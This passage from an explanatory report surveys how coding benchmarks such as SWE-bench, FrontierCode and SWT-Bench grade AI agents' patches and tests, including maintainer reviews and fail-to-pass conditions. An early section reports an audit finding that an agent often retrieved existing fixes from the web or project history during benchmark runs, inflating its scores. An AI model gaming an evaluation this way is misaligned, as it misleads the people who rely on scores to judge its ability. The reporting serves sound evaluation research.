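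Brand and Denain reject the label. Many projects' bug report forms ask for a suggested fix, so an agent that reads one is doing what a maintainer would do. Suggestions can also mislead. The suggestion in one Verified issue was a type of warning that the merged patch didn't use. Their position seems right if the aim is to measure how an agent copes with real bug reports. But a task that includes the answer is poor evidence of whether an agent can diagnose a fault, and those tasks would be simple to report separately.

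Looking up the merged fix during a run is harder to defend. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, describes an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at the model's highest effort setting. An AI auditor read the full record of each run without knowing whether it had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs the model had retrieved the existing fix, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the project's own history, instead of deriving one.

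Jain then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score for an older model, Opus 4.6, changed by less than a percentage point.

The 63% and the 14-point fall measure different things. The retrieved fixes account for about 55% of all tasks, but the score dropped by only a quarter of that. So on most of the tasks where Opus 4.8 looked up the answer, it apparently could have written a passing fix itself. This is somewhat reassuring about the model's ability but not about the score, which would have rated a much weaker programmer with a good search engine just as highly.

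Blocking the internet also removes legitimate help such as documentation, so some of the fall may come from losing that help rather than losing answers. The tiny change for Opus 4.6 suggests that this effect is small. Cursor's auditor is a model, and Jain gives no error rate for it. Telling a model to keep working without stopping also made lookups more common. Cursor has an interest in promoting its private benchmark over public ones, but it published these results even though its own model had the largest gap on Pro.

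The lookups also change the rankings. Jain lists scores for 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, with and without the restrictions. Under the restrictions, the top three keep their order, but Composer 2.5 drops from ninth to last and Opus 4.6 at its highest setting climbs from 15th to eighth. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.76, slightly below the figure for SWE-ABS's tests on Verified. The gap between the best and worst scores also shrinks, from 15.9 to 10.4 points.

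### Why better tests don't solve this

Split C into S, the share of tasks on which the agent works out a correct patch, and K, the share on which it gets a correct patch by remembering or retrieving one:

**R = (S + K)(1 − b) + (1 − S − K)a**

Perfect tests would reduce a and b to zero and leave R = S + K. They still couldn't separate S from K, because a copied reference patch behaves the same as the reference. SWE-ABS accepted a new test only if the reference patch passed it, so an agent that reproduced that patch from memory would pass every new test. Stronger tests could even widen that agent's lead over one that works out its own fixes.

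Fresh or secret tasks reduce K but don't affect a. Deng and Da designed Pro to use code that models had not trained on, partly by choosing public projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse. OpenAI's probes found contamination to be rarer and milder on Pro than on Verified, and no model could recite a complete reference patch. Yet SWE-ABS's tests lowered scores on Pro about as much as on Verified. Agents also found Pro's fixes online during runs, which keeping the code out of training doesn't prevent.

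The problems do interact when a test requires something that the issue never states. By OpenAI's count, about 24% of Pro's public tasks have a main fault that can cause a correct patch to fail. If those tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, no agent could honestly score above about 76%. In Cursor's runs, Opus 4.8 scored well above that line with open access and a little below it without. This result would be expected if the lookups supplied the unstated details, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the overall score doesn't show which tasks the model failed, and agents can work out some unstated details from the surrounding code.

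### The case for resolve rates

The best-known defence of the benchmark's quality comes from Brand and Denain, writing in 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They estimated that only 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks were flawed. They pointed out that maintainers had merged every reference patch and that three people had reviewed every task. They then checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five agents had solved for unclear issues and overly strict tests, and found that 14 were flawed. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks implied that about 6% of the benchmark was flawed, and extending it to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

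Brand and Denain were deliberately harsh in estimating how many tasks were flawed. For example, they counted one task as flawed because the issue mentioned negative hours and the tests also covered negative minutes, which many programmers would regard as a fair test. OpenAI's later audit still found more flawed tasks than their upper figure. Their estimate also does not cover false acceptances, because they searched among tasks that agents fail, which would not reveal tests that are too easy to pass. They acknowledged that wrong patches might be inflating scores.

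Epoch has since grown more critical. It now labels Verified "Flawed", and in October 2026 it launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as an initiative to audit AI benchmarks. But it still quotes the 5–10% estimate and runs the benchmark. These positions are consistent, because a flawed benchmark can be good enough for comparing agents whose abilities differ widely.

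SWE-ABS's tests reject between 21% and 34% of the passing patches of 29 models that share a scaffold, so correcting for false acceptances multiplies each model's score by between 0.66 and 0.79. A model with 72% would therefore stay level with or ahead of one with 60%, even if it got the lowest multiplier and the other got the highest. A second correction is needed because some tests are too strict and reject correct patches. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests added between 6.6 and 12 points to each leading agent's score on Verified. If both corrections favored the lower-scoring model as much as these ranges allow, the higher-scoring one would need about 80% to be sure of beating 60%. This worst case is crude and unlikely, since the strongest models tend to have the lowest share of rejected patches.

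By this standard, the long-run rise in scores is real, because no plausible adjustment for weak tests would erase it. The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Lowering the later score by 20.7 points, the largest drop that Jain found for any model on Pro, still leaves it at almost 60%.

Resolve rates are also consistent. Stanford University's AIMS lab fitted a Rasch model, which exam designers commonly use, to the results of 134 systems on Verified's 500 tasks. The model gives each system one number for ability, θ, and each task one number for difficulty, z, and predicts the chance of a pass from θ − z alone. The lab fitted the model to 80% of the results and used it to predict the rest. When one pass and one failure were picked at random from those remaining results, the model had given the pass the higher chance 94% of the time.

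Systems that do well on one part of the benchmark evidently do well on other parts. That supports treating the score as a measure of something stable, though this could include memorization. A model that predicts which tasks an agent will resolve must also get some of its accuracy from differences between tasks, since many results can be predicted just by knowing which tasks nearly every agent passes. In such a model, a task whose test rejects every honest solution is indistinguishable from a very hard task.

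Running a test suite also costs far less than paying engineers to read patches, and anyone can repeat the grading and get nearly the same answer. This openness allowed outsiders to find many of the faults. Yu and colleagues, for example, could rerun other teams' patches because the leaderboard publishes them. Expert reviewers might judge each patch better, but few outsiders could check their verdicts for as many patches.

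Resolve rates can be used to compare models only if the set-up stays fixed, because scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Epoch AI's scores improved significantly in February 2026 when it upgraded its scaffold, software environments and limits on model output without changing the models. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek's R1 model with their own tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different scaffold.

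If those conditions hold and the agents cannot access the fixes, resolve rates are good for tracking progress over years, separating strong agents from weak ones, and checking whether a new version of an agent has become much worse. Two versions of an agent usually share most of their training data and behavior, so their error rates are probably similar, and a small difference between their resolve rates is more informative than the same difference between unrelated agents.

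Resolve rates are a poor guide for choosing between the leading models. When the top three models on Verified all score above 96%, they differ by a handful of tasks at most, far fewer than the number of tasks with known faults. Ganhotra notes that companies buy coding tools based on these scores and wants every leaderboard to publish checks for leaked solutions. A buyer would learn more from price, or from a trial on the company's own code.

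A comparison also cannot settle a question about an absolute level. A safety policy may require knowing whether a model can do a certain kind of work unaided, which depends on S. A business may want to know how many of an agent's patches it can merge unread, which depends on the share of passing patches that are wrong. Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that very high scores on Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own. That still seems fair for familiar open-source projects, if it means that models can fix most such issues. But a score of 97% does not show that models fix 97% of them correctly, or that they would fix the same share in a private codebase that no model has seen.

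## Whether maintainers would accept the patch

Maintainers may still request changes to a patch that fixes the bug and breaks nothing. They have to maintain the code afterwards, so they also care whether the patch is readable, follows the project's conventions, and changes only the files it needs to. Acceptability is the only one of the four standards of correctness that depends on how the code is written as well as on what it does.

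In one task from jsonschema, a C++ project, the agent has to write a function called LOG_WARNING, which prints a warning to the error stream (the channel a program uses for error messages), and use it for every warning in the codebase. Some of these warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each through LOG_WARNING and wrote the others directly to the error stream. Users would see the same text either way, so no test of the program's present behaviour could detect the difference. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe this as a failure because the patch assumes that LOG_WARNING will always write to the error stream. If a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of a multi-line warning will go to the file and the rest won't.

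### METR's review of passing patches

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published the most direct measurement of this gap in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches, and METR used the 31 that had failed for a separate check.

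The maintainers reviewed each patch as a pull request on a private copy of their project, as it stood at the time of the issue. They accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI, though they may have guessed from the style or recognised a human patch that their project had already merged.

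Some of the conditions favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, though a real project might have required them, and removed debugging files the agents had left behind. On the other hand, the projects' automatic checks couldn't run on the old code, so the maintainers had to judge the patches by reading them, although METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests.

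To find out how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were, METR also slipped in 47 of the original human patches. The projects had already merged all of these, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a particular patch is unfit, and METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The benchmark score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the benchmark's tests.

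Averaged over the five models, the benchmark score was 34.9 percentage points above the merge rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7. Those two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them, an estimated 57.6% for the benchmark and 22.7% for the maintainers:

**Before: 57.6 − 22.7 = 34.9 points**

**After: 57.6 − 22.7/0.68 = 57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2 points**

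METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after adjusting for noise. On these averages, the rejected share is 61% before the adjustment and 42% after it.

The adjustment uses the same formula that converts a resolve rate into a share of correct patches, C = (R − a)/(1 − a − b), with the maintainers' decisions in place of the test results. METR sets b, the chance that maintainers refuse a good patch, at 32%, and a, the chance that they accept a bad one, at zero. Setting a at zero favors the agents. If maintainers accept 10% of the patches they should refuse, the share of passing patches that deserve merging drops from 58% to 51%.

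The baseline also comes from only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at the lower end of that range and 30 at the upper, so its size is rather uncertain, but a gap remains throughout the range.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, which a patch met if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it, which suggests that many of the rejections were over small problems. The agents' pass rate was still 23.8 points below their benchmark scores. Dividing that pass rate by 85%, to adjust for the human patches that also failed, would narrow the gap to about 18 points.

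The main calculation assumes that maintainers would refuse every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR showed them the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a patch the maintainers would accept. That is lower than in the audits of Verified, which found overly strict tests in 15% of tasks or more. But METR's check is weak evidence of how often the tests reject *correct* patches, because METR didn't choose the 31 at random and its reviewers could refuse a correct patch for its style.

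### Why the maintainers refused

METR sorted the refusals of passing patches by main reason. A patch could be refused because it didn't resolve the issue properly ("core functionality"), broke other code, or had poor code quality, for instance by being long-winded or ignoring the project's standards. A few refusals had no recorded reason. Failures of core functionality and damage to other code are semantic faults that better tests could in principle catch.

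The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. The merge rate hardly changed with Claude 4 Opus, but many tasks that the earlier model had failed outright now had patches whose only fault was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models.

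Tests added by other researchers give a rough estimate of how much of the gap is semantic. PatchDiff's results imply that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, and SWE-ABS's tests reject about 20%. METR's adjusted refusal rate is 42%, so between a quarter and a half of the gap would be semantic, and the rest would come from how the code is written. These proportions are only a guess, because the three studies used different agents, and a maintainer who can't run anything will miss some faults that a test would find.

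METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code. It also does not claim that the comparison between agents and people was fair, because the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. METR still regards benchmarks as useful evidence for comparing models, but it objects to reading a score of 60% as meaning that an agent would resolve 60% of a project's issues.

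METR's evidence on trends is much weaker. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score (standard error 5.5), but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when only models that were the best available at release are counted. All five models also predate those that score above 96% on Verified. The newer models may write better patches, or they may have moved still more tasks from failing the tests to passing them with badly written code.

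### Review comments as tests

Reviewing patches takes up maintainers' time, and two maintainers may disagree about the same patch. In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems by turning what reviewers ask for into tests that anyone can run.

One of their examples is a pull request to Pydantic, a library for checking data. The contributor had added a way to leave certain extra fields out of the output. It worked, but it changed a public interface that other people's programs relied on, so a reviewer suggested adding a new parameter instead. The contributor's first version would pass a test that checks whether the fields are left out, but fail one that checks whether the old interface still works.

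SWE-Gate contains 303 tasks from 75 Python projects, built in the following way:

1. Collect merged pull requests with their review comments. A language model splits the comments into single requests, and a filter removes those about formatting, naming, typing errors, documentation or tests, along with anything too vague to check.
2. Keep a request only if it adds something to the issue and a separate test could check it. The result is a *constraint*, such as "the error message must name the unsupported data type".
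3. Have an agent find a suitable place in another project and plant a bug there, so that the model being tested can't simply remember the original fix.
4. Write a functional test for the bug, a constraint test, and two repairs. Both repairs must pass the functional test, but only one may pass the constraint test.
5. Screen the finished task with a language model, then have a person inspect it.

He and colleagues ran four models on the same simple scaffold. They gave each model the issue and a written description of the constraint, but hid both sets of tests. Of 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34.3%) broke the constraint. GPT-5.5 had the lowest violation rate, at 29.5% (67 of 227 passing repairs), and GPT-4o-mini had the highest, at 53.6% (15 of 28). Because the models were told the constraint, the usual defence that nobody could have guessed the requirement doesn't apply.

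He and colleagues also ran the models without telling them the constraint, which is closer to an ordinary SWE-bench issue. Their percentages work out to 706 patches that passed the functional tests, of which 346 (49%) broke the constraint. GPT-5.5 passed both sets of tests on 41.3% of tasks when it wasn't told the constraint and on 52.8% when it was. This is relevant to METR's point about single attempts, because a constraint is roughly what a contributor learns from the first round of review. Telling GPT-5.5 the constraint helped, but more than a quarter of its working repairs still broke it.

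GPT-5.4-mini fixed the planted bug on 71.6% of tasks without the extra instruction and 61.7% with it, perhaps because the instruction steered it away from a simple repair. He and colleagues ran each model only once per task and condition, so some of that difference may be luck.

The 34.3% doesn't estimate how many passing patches a reviewer would reject. SWE-Gate leaves out the many tasks in ordinary projects where every sensible repair would satisfy the constraint anyway, which raises the figure, but its filter also removes most of what people mean by style, which has the opposite effect. The remaining constraints are close to semantic correctness. About half the tasks involve how the program reports errors, and others concern compatibility with older code or bugs that occur in more than one place. Constraints about repeated bugs were among the hardest, with GPT-5.5 meeting 63% of them in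 its working repairs and GPT-5.4-mini 46%. An agent that repairs only the reported case has written an incomplete fix by most people's standards.

### FrontierCode

The LOG_WARNING task comes from FrontierCode, the Cognition benchmark for which maintainers write the grading criteria. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for the projects they look after, and each task took over 40 hours. Version 2.0, released in October 2026, mostly keeps the method that Lu and colleagues describe for the first version:

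| What the maintainer's criteria cover | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs hidden tests, which a language model may first adapt to the names and wording in the agent's patch |
| Existing features, build and style rules | Runs the project's own commands |
| The agent's tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Sets limits on which files and how many lines may change |
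| Code quality | Asks a language model to judge the patch against written criteria |

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets, so it might lose a few points for poor readability.

A FrontierCode grader can handle unstated names like the one in pylint-4551 by renaming the function in the test and then running it. But a language model with permission to edit tests may also edit out a legitimate failure. To guard against such errors, each task's author tries to get a bad solution past the grader, then writes a valid solution that differs from the standard one and checks whether it passes.

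Unlike SWE-bench, FrontierCode also grades the tests that an agent writes, since a maintainer would usually want a bug fix to include one. Requiring the agent's tests to fail on the original code excludes tests that pass whatever the program does. But a test that expects the wrong answer may also fail on the original code, so a separate criterion is needed to check that the test is correct.

Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting conditions that the instructions don't state but an agent could infer from them and the code. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one function and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Cognition also rewrote many of the reference solutions. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from what the project merged, often because a review revealed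 a neglected edge case.

When version 2.0 launched, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An acceptable patch can lose points on non-blockers, so 49.1% isn't the share of the model's patches that maintainers would merge. The share that clears every blocker must be at least as high as the score and is probably higher.

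Cognition has an interest in a benchmark that shows coding is unsolved and products like its own are needed. It doesn't seem to have tilted the results towards its own model, SWE-2, which fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0, and from third place to sixth among the eight models listed. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the grading. When Lu and colleagues introduced the benchmark, they planned to keep the tasks private to prevent contamination. They claim an error rate 81% below that of SWE-bench Pro, but the figure comes from Cognition's own analysis, and they apply it in one place to false acceptances and in another to both false acceptances and false rejections. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels version 1.1 "Not enough info" and notes that the models ran in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Cognition's own agent, Devin.

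Like a resolve rate, FrontierCode combines different failures in one number, which makes it a weak measure of whether the bug was fixed. A patch that leaves half the bug in place scores zero, and so does one that prints the right warning in the wrong style. Readers need the results for each criterion to tell these failures apart.

### Code quality in newer models

Software can measure some aspects of quality without reviewers. In July, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) used it in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* to measure non-functional quality, which includes security, ease of maintenance, speed and memory use. They compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite.

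The later Claude model resolved 133 tasks and the earlier one 108, while the later DeepSeek model resolved 133 and the earlier one 79. Because different problems require different code, the main comparison covers only the tasks that both models in a pair resolved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. Two code-checking tools, CodeQL and CodeScene, found no significant difference between the older and newer models' patches. Opus 4.6's patches used about 2% more memory than Sonnet 4's when the tests ran, a negligible difference.

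This is weak evidence that quality has not changed. CodeQL gave the two Claude patches the same result on 66 of the 71 shared tasks. With only five differences, the statistical test could not have reached the usual threshold even if all five had favored the same model. The comparison also leaves out the tasks that only the newer model resolved, which are the ones that raise its score.

CodeQL reported more warnings after the patch than before for 50.5% of the human reference patches, compared with 5.3% to 14.8% of the models' patches, depending on the model. CodeScene's figure for the human patches was 19.6%, within the models' range of 15.8% to 26.3%. Yet maintainers had merged all of the human patches. It seems more likely that warning counts are a poor guide to what maintainers care about than that they were happy to merge worse code, partly because CodeQL can report an old problem as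 new when a patch merely moves the code. Sun and colleagues treat the counts as changes in a tool's report, not as direct evidence of code quality. These tools can't replace METR's reviewers, who did see code quality improve between two Claude models.

### Noise and taste

Whether a project merges a pull request depends on much besides the patch. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests by people and AI agents and found that attributes of the submitter had the most influence on whether they were merged. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 bug fixes by five coding agents. Unmerged fixes often failed tests or were incomplete, but timing and workflow problems unrelated to the code were also common.

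Raw merge rates can favour agents even when agents do worse than people within the same project. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares pull requests to files that configure servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9% of those from people and 87.4% of those from agents whose involvement nobody had disclosed, but the agents' pull requests were concentrated in projects that merge a higher share of all pull requests. Within the same project, and allowing for size and date, the merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower for undisclosed agents than for people, and 10.4 points lower for disclosed agents. Prejudice against AI may explain some of the difference between disclosed and undisclosed agents, although people may also disclose an agent's help more often on some kinds of work than on others.

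Many merges also involve little scrutiny, so a project's merge history is a poor substitute for asking maintainers to review patches. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review.

METR's design avoids most of this. Its reviewers didn't know who had submitted a patch, had to read every one, and judged the human patches under the same conditions. The human patches fared better than the agents' patches, so the refusals weren't pure noise. METR can't show how far two maintainers would agree, because no two of them reviewed the same patch. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 43.1 for pytest. Because pytest had only one reviewer, nobody can tell whether the project has high standards or only that reviewer does.

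Maintainers' taste is harder to remove than noise because it is consistent. If maintainers dislike the way a model writes code, they will mark it down every time, and a human baseline won't correct for that. Whether this is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. A company deciding whether to let an agent contribute to its code should count its reviewers' taste, since they will be the ones rejecting patches. Someone who wants to know whether a model can repair software without help should ignore taste and count the patches that maintainers in METR's study rejected over code quality as successes. A patch that breaks other code is still a failure, even if a hurried maintainer would have merged it.

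## Writing a test that reproduces the bug

Two benchmarks from 2024 grade only the tests an agent writes, which SWE-bench doesn't grade at all. The agent gets an issue from SWE-bench and the faulty code, and has to write a reproduction test, which fails because of the bug and will pass once someone has fixed it.

The kernS crash in SymPy is an easy case because the user's report includes the text that caused it. An agent only has to write a test that calls kernS on that text and checks for the right answer.

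### The fail-to-pass condition

Let *old* be the code as it stood when the user reported the issue, and *new* the same code with the reference patch applied. Running a test s on either version gives a pass or a fail. Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *SWT-Bench*, count a single test as reproducing the issue if

**run(s, old) = fail and run(s, new) = pass**

Agents often write several tests at once. A set of tests T reproduces the issue if

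**run(s, old) = fail for at least one s in T, and run(s, new) = pass for every s in T**

A successful set therefore contains at least one fail-to-pass test, and it may also contain tests that pass on both the old and new code. If any test fails on the new code, the whole set is unsuccessful, because a correct repair would fail that test.

Before the fix exists, an agent can confirm that its test fails on the old code, but not that it will pass on the repaired code. A misspelled function name or a wrong expected answer also makes a test fail, and that test will keep failing after the repair. The agent has to work out from the error message whether its test fails because of the bug.

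### Two benchmarks made from SWE-bench

Any repair task with a reference patch can become a test-writing task. The reference patch is then used in grading, and the tests from the pull request become one possible answer. Mündler and colleagues converted SWE-bench this way, dropping 311 of its 2,294 tasks, mostly because some of the developers' own tests failed or timed out even with the reference patch. The resulting benchmark, SWT-Bench, contains the other 1,983 tasks, and a Lite version that is cheaper to run has 276.

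The best agent in 2024, SWE-agent running GPT-4, succeeded on 18.5% of the Lite tasks. SWE-agent is a repair agent, and adapting it to write tests took little more than a new prompt. The team replaced phrases such as "solve the issue" with "create unit tests that cover the issue" and told the agent to run its tests before submitting them.

IBM researchers built the other benchmark, *TDD-Bench Verified* (Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues, 2024), and named it after test-driven development (TDD), the practice of writing tests before the code. They started from the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and kept 449. They dropped seven tasks that they could not run and another 44 in which the developers' own tests did not meet the fail-to-pass condition or reached none of the lines that the reference patch changed. TDD-Bench Verified runs only the tests that the agent added or changed, whereas SWT-Bench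 runs whole test files.

Both benchmarks also measure how much of the changed code the tests run. TDD-Bench Verified includes this in its score:

**adequacy = (deleted lines run on the old code + added lines run on the new code) / (all deleted lines + all added lines)**

Each task's score is its adequacy, a number between 0 and 1, if the tests meet the fail-to-pass condition, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all tasks, multiplied by 100.

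Coverage can show that a fail-to-pass test leaves part of the fix untested. In django-13401, when two models inherited a field from the same abstract model, Django treated the two copies as equal. GPT-4o's test checks that the copies are unequal, and the developers' test also checks their sort order. Both tests fail before the fix and pass after it, but GPT-4o's covers 71% of the changed lines and the developers' covers 96%. A patch that left the sort order wrong could pass GPT-4o's test.

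But high coverage doesn't mean that a test checks the result. When GPT-4o wrote tests with IBM's tool, 35% of those that missed the fail-to-pass condition still covered every changed line. In SWT-Bench's data, the projects' existing tests already ran an average of 70% of the lines that the reference patch would change, yet almost none of those tests failed because of the bug.

Coverage also has little effect on the final score, because tests that meet the condition nearly always cover most of the change. GPT-4o's best result was a fail-to-pass rate of 23.6% and a combined score of 22.6.

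### Filtering patches with generated tests

A newly reported bug usually has no test, so a generated test may be the only automatic check on a proposed fix. Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both fixes and tests, and kept a fix only if all the generated tests passed with it. Of the fixes they kept, 47.8% also passed SWE-bench's tests (precision), more than double the share without the filter. The filter kept 20% of all the fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests (recall).

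For every 100 fixes that SWE-bench would accept, the filter keeps 20 and discards 80. It also keeps about 22 fixes that SWE-bench would reject. The filter could suit a team that can easily generate many attempts but has little time for review. It is a poor choice if each issue gets only one attempt.

The low recall probably comes from faulty tests. SWE-agent wrote at least one test that failed on the old code in 48% of the Lite tasks, but it wrote a fail-to-pass test in only 17%. Most of its failing tests would also have failed on the reference patch, so they would reject almost any correct fix.

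Newer tools seem to have higher precision. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on TDD-Bench Verified in which 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the generated tests. Of those, 50 failed the hidden tests, a precision of 78%. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed, a precision of 67%. When the models revised their patches using the generated tests, more patches passed those tests, but precision fell to 75% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 64% for GPT-4o.

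### Results in 2026

Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent results in *Multi-SWT-Bench*, a benchmark of 1,963 tasks from 51 projects in eight programming languages. They ran 12 combinations of agent and model on a subset of 340 tasks. The table shows the three best models and, for comparison, the best agent of 2024 on SWT-Bench Lite, which is easier to run.

| Agent and model | A test fails on the old code | A test is fail-to-pass | The whole set succeeds |
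|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 79.4% | 65.3% |
| MOpenHands, Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.3% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 84.1% | 69.1% | 56.5% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4 (2024) | 46.4% | 19.2% | 18.5% |

Claude Opus 5 wrote a fail-to-pass test for 79% of the issues, but in 14% it also wrote a test that failed on the repaired code, which invalidated the set. The strongest agent now fails more often because one of its tests doesn't pass on the repaired code than because it can't write a test that fails on the original code.

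Python was the easiest language. Every combination did better on Python than overall, and worse on Go and C++. Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5% of the Python tasks, 52.5% of the C++ tasks and 50% of the Java tasks. Each figure comes from only 40 tasks, so small differences between languages mean little.

The same model resolves 97% of SWE-bench Verified, according to Vals AI. Different tasks and scaffolds account for some of the gap between 97% and 82.5%, but writing tests appears to leave more room for improvement. Test-writing scores also distinguish models that are similarly good at repairs. OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, uses SWT-Bench as a separate testing category in the model index it launched in January 2026. Three months later, it reported that many models did well at fixing Python issues, while Claude models were far ahead on testing.

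Some failures come from conditions that the issue doesn't mention. A user of Day.js, a JavaScript library for dates, reported that it described how long ago a date was incorrectly, and gave both the date and the expected text. A test that only copies these can't reproduce the bug, because the answer depends on the current date. The test has to set the clock and load the right plugins first.

In other cases the grading is at fault. For Catch2, a testing tool for C++, an agent wrote four tests that all passed with the reference patch. But Catch2 has an old test that runs many others and compares their combined output with a saved copy. The four new tests changed that output, so the old test failed and the agent's answer counted as a failure, though a developer would have updated the saved copy.

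In *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) classified 435 failed tests written by two open-source tools. Mechanical failures, such as a wrong file path, and implementation mistakes, such as input that never triggers the bug, were more common than misread requirements. Many of these seem easy to repair. When the researchers expanded the issue with advice about the type of failure, 7 of 11 attempts produced a better test.

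### Private code and missing names

*Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2026) compares open-source Java projects with private code. Its tool, e-Otter++, rewrites the issue in five ways, writes a test for each version and for the original, and revises each test after running it on the old code. A language model then picks one of the six tests. On 250 open-source tasks, the chosen test met the fail-to-pass condition 46.4% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 43.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With either model, at least one of the six tests met it on 54.8% of tasks, so choosing the wrong test lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points.

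The team also tried 150 issues from an internal IBM project. A simpler version of the tool, which writes one test per issue, had succeeded on 40% of the open-source tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It succeeded on six of the internal issues, or 4%.

Memorization of open-source code may explain part of that drop, but the internal issues also included far more feature requests (84%, compared with 29% of the open-source issues). A test for a new feature has to call classes and functions that don't exist yet, so it fails with the reference patch unless it uses the names the developers later chose. The reverse happens in pylint-4551, where a correct patch fails unless it uses the name in the test.

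When the researchers added the new names to the issues, the success rate rose to 20%. On the 24 internal issues that were bug reports, the rate reached 46%, about the same as on open-source bugs. But a language model had taken those names from the finished patches, so these figures show what the tool could do with help from a developer who had already planned the fix.

### Rigorous, lax and misaligned tests

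The fail-to-pass condition compares a test's results on only two versions of the code, so a test can meet it and still accept a wrong repair. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) shows this with sympy-21612, in which SymPy leaves out the brackets when it prints a fraction whose denominator has the form 1/X. It prints c/(1/X) as c/1/X, which means c divided by X.

The reference patch widens a check in SymPy's printing code so that it recognizes these denominators. An incorrect patch leaves the check alone and simplifies the expression before printing it, so that the awkward denominator disappears. Three generated tests all fail on the old code but treat the two patches differently:

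| Kind of test | What the test requires | Reference patch | Incorrect patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | The exact printed text for two expressions | Passes | Fails |
| Lax | Any text other than the known wrong one | Passes | Passes |
| Misaligned | The simplified form, c*(a**3+b) | Fails | Passes |

The rigorous and lax tests both meet the fail-to-pass condition, so SWT-Bench would give them the same credit.

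To sort tests at scale, the researchers had GPT-5-mini write 280 mutants of the reference patch for each task. They wanted patches that look plausible but leave the bug in place. Some instructions told the model to hide an error message, to repair only one of several affected places, to add a special case for the test's input, or to substitute a similar but wrong operation. The researchers then ran each mutant on the generated test and on the developers' test, and counted the four possible outcomes:

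| | Passes the developers' test | Fails the developers' test |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the generated test** | α | β |
| **Fails the generated test** | γ | δ |

The mutants in β are the ones that the generated test lets through and the developers' test catches. The *laxity rate* is their share of the total:

**laxity rate = β / (α + β + γ + δ)**

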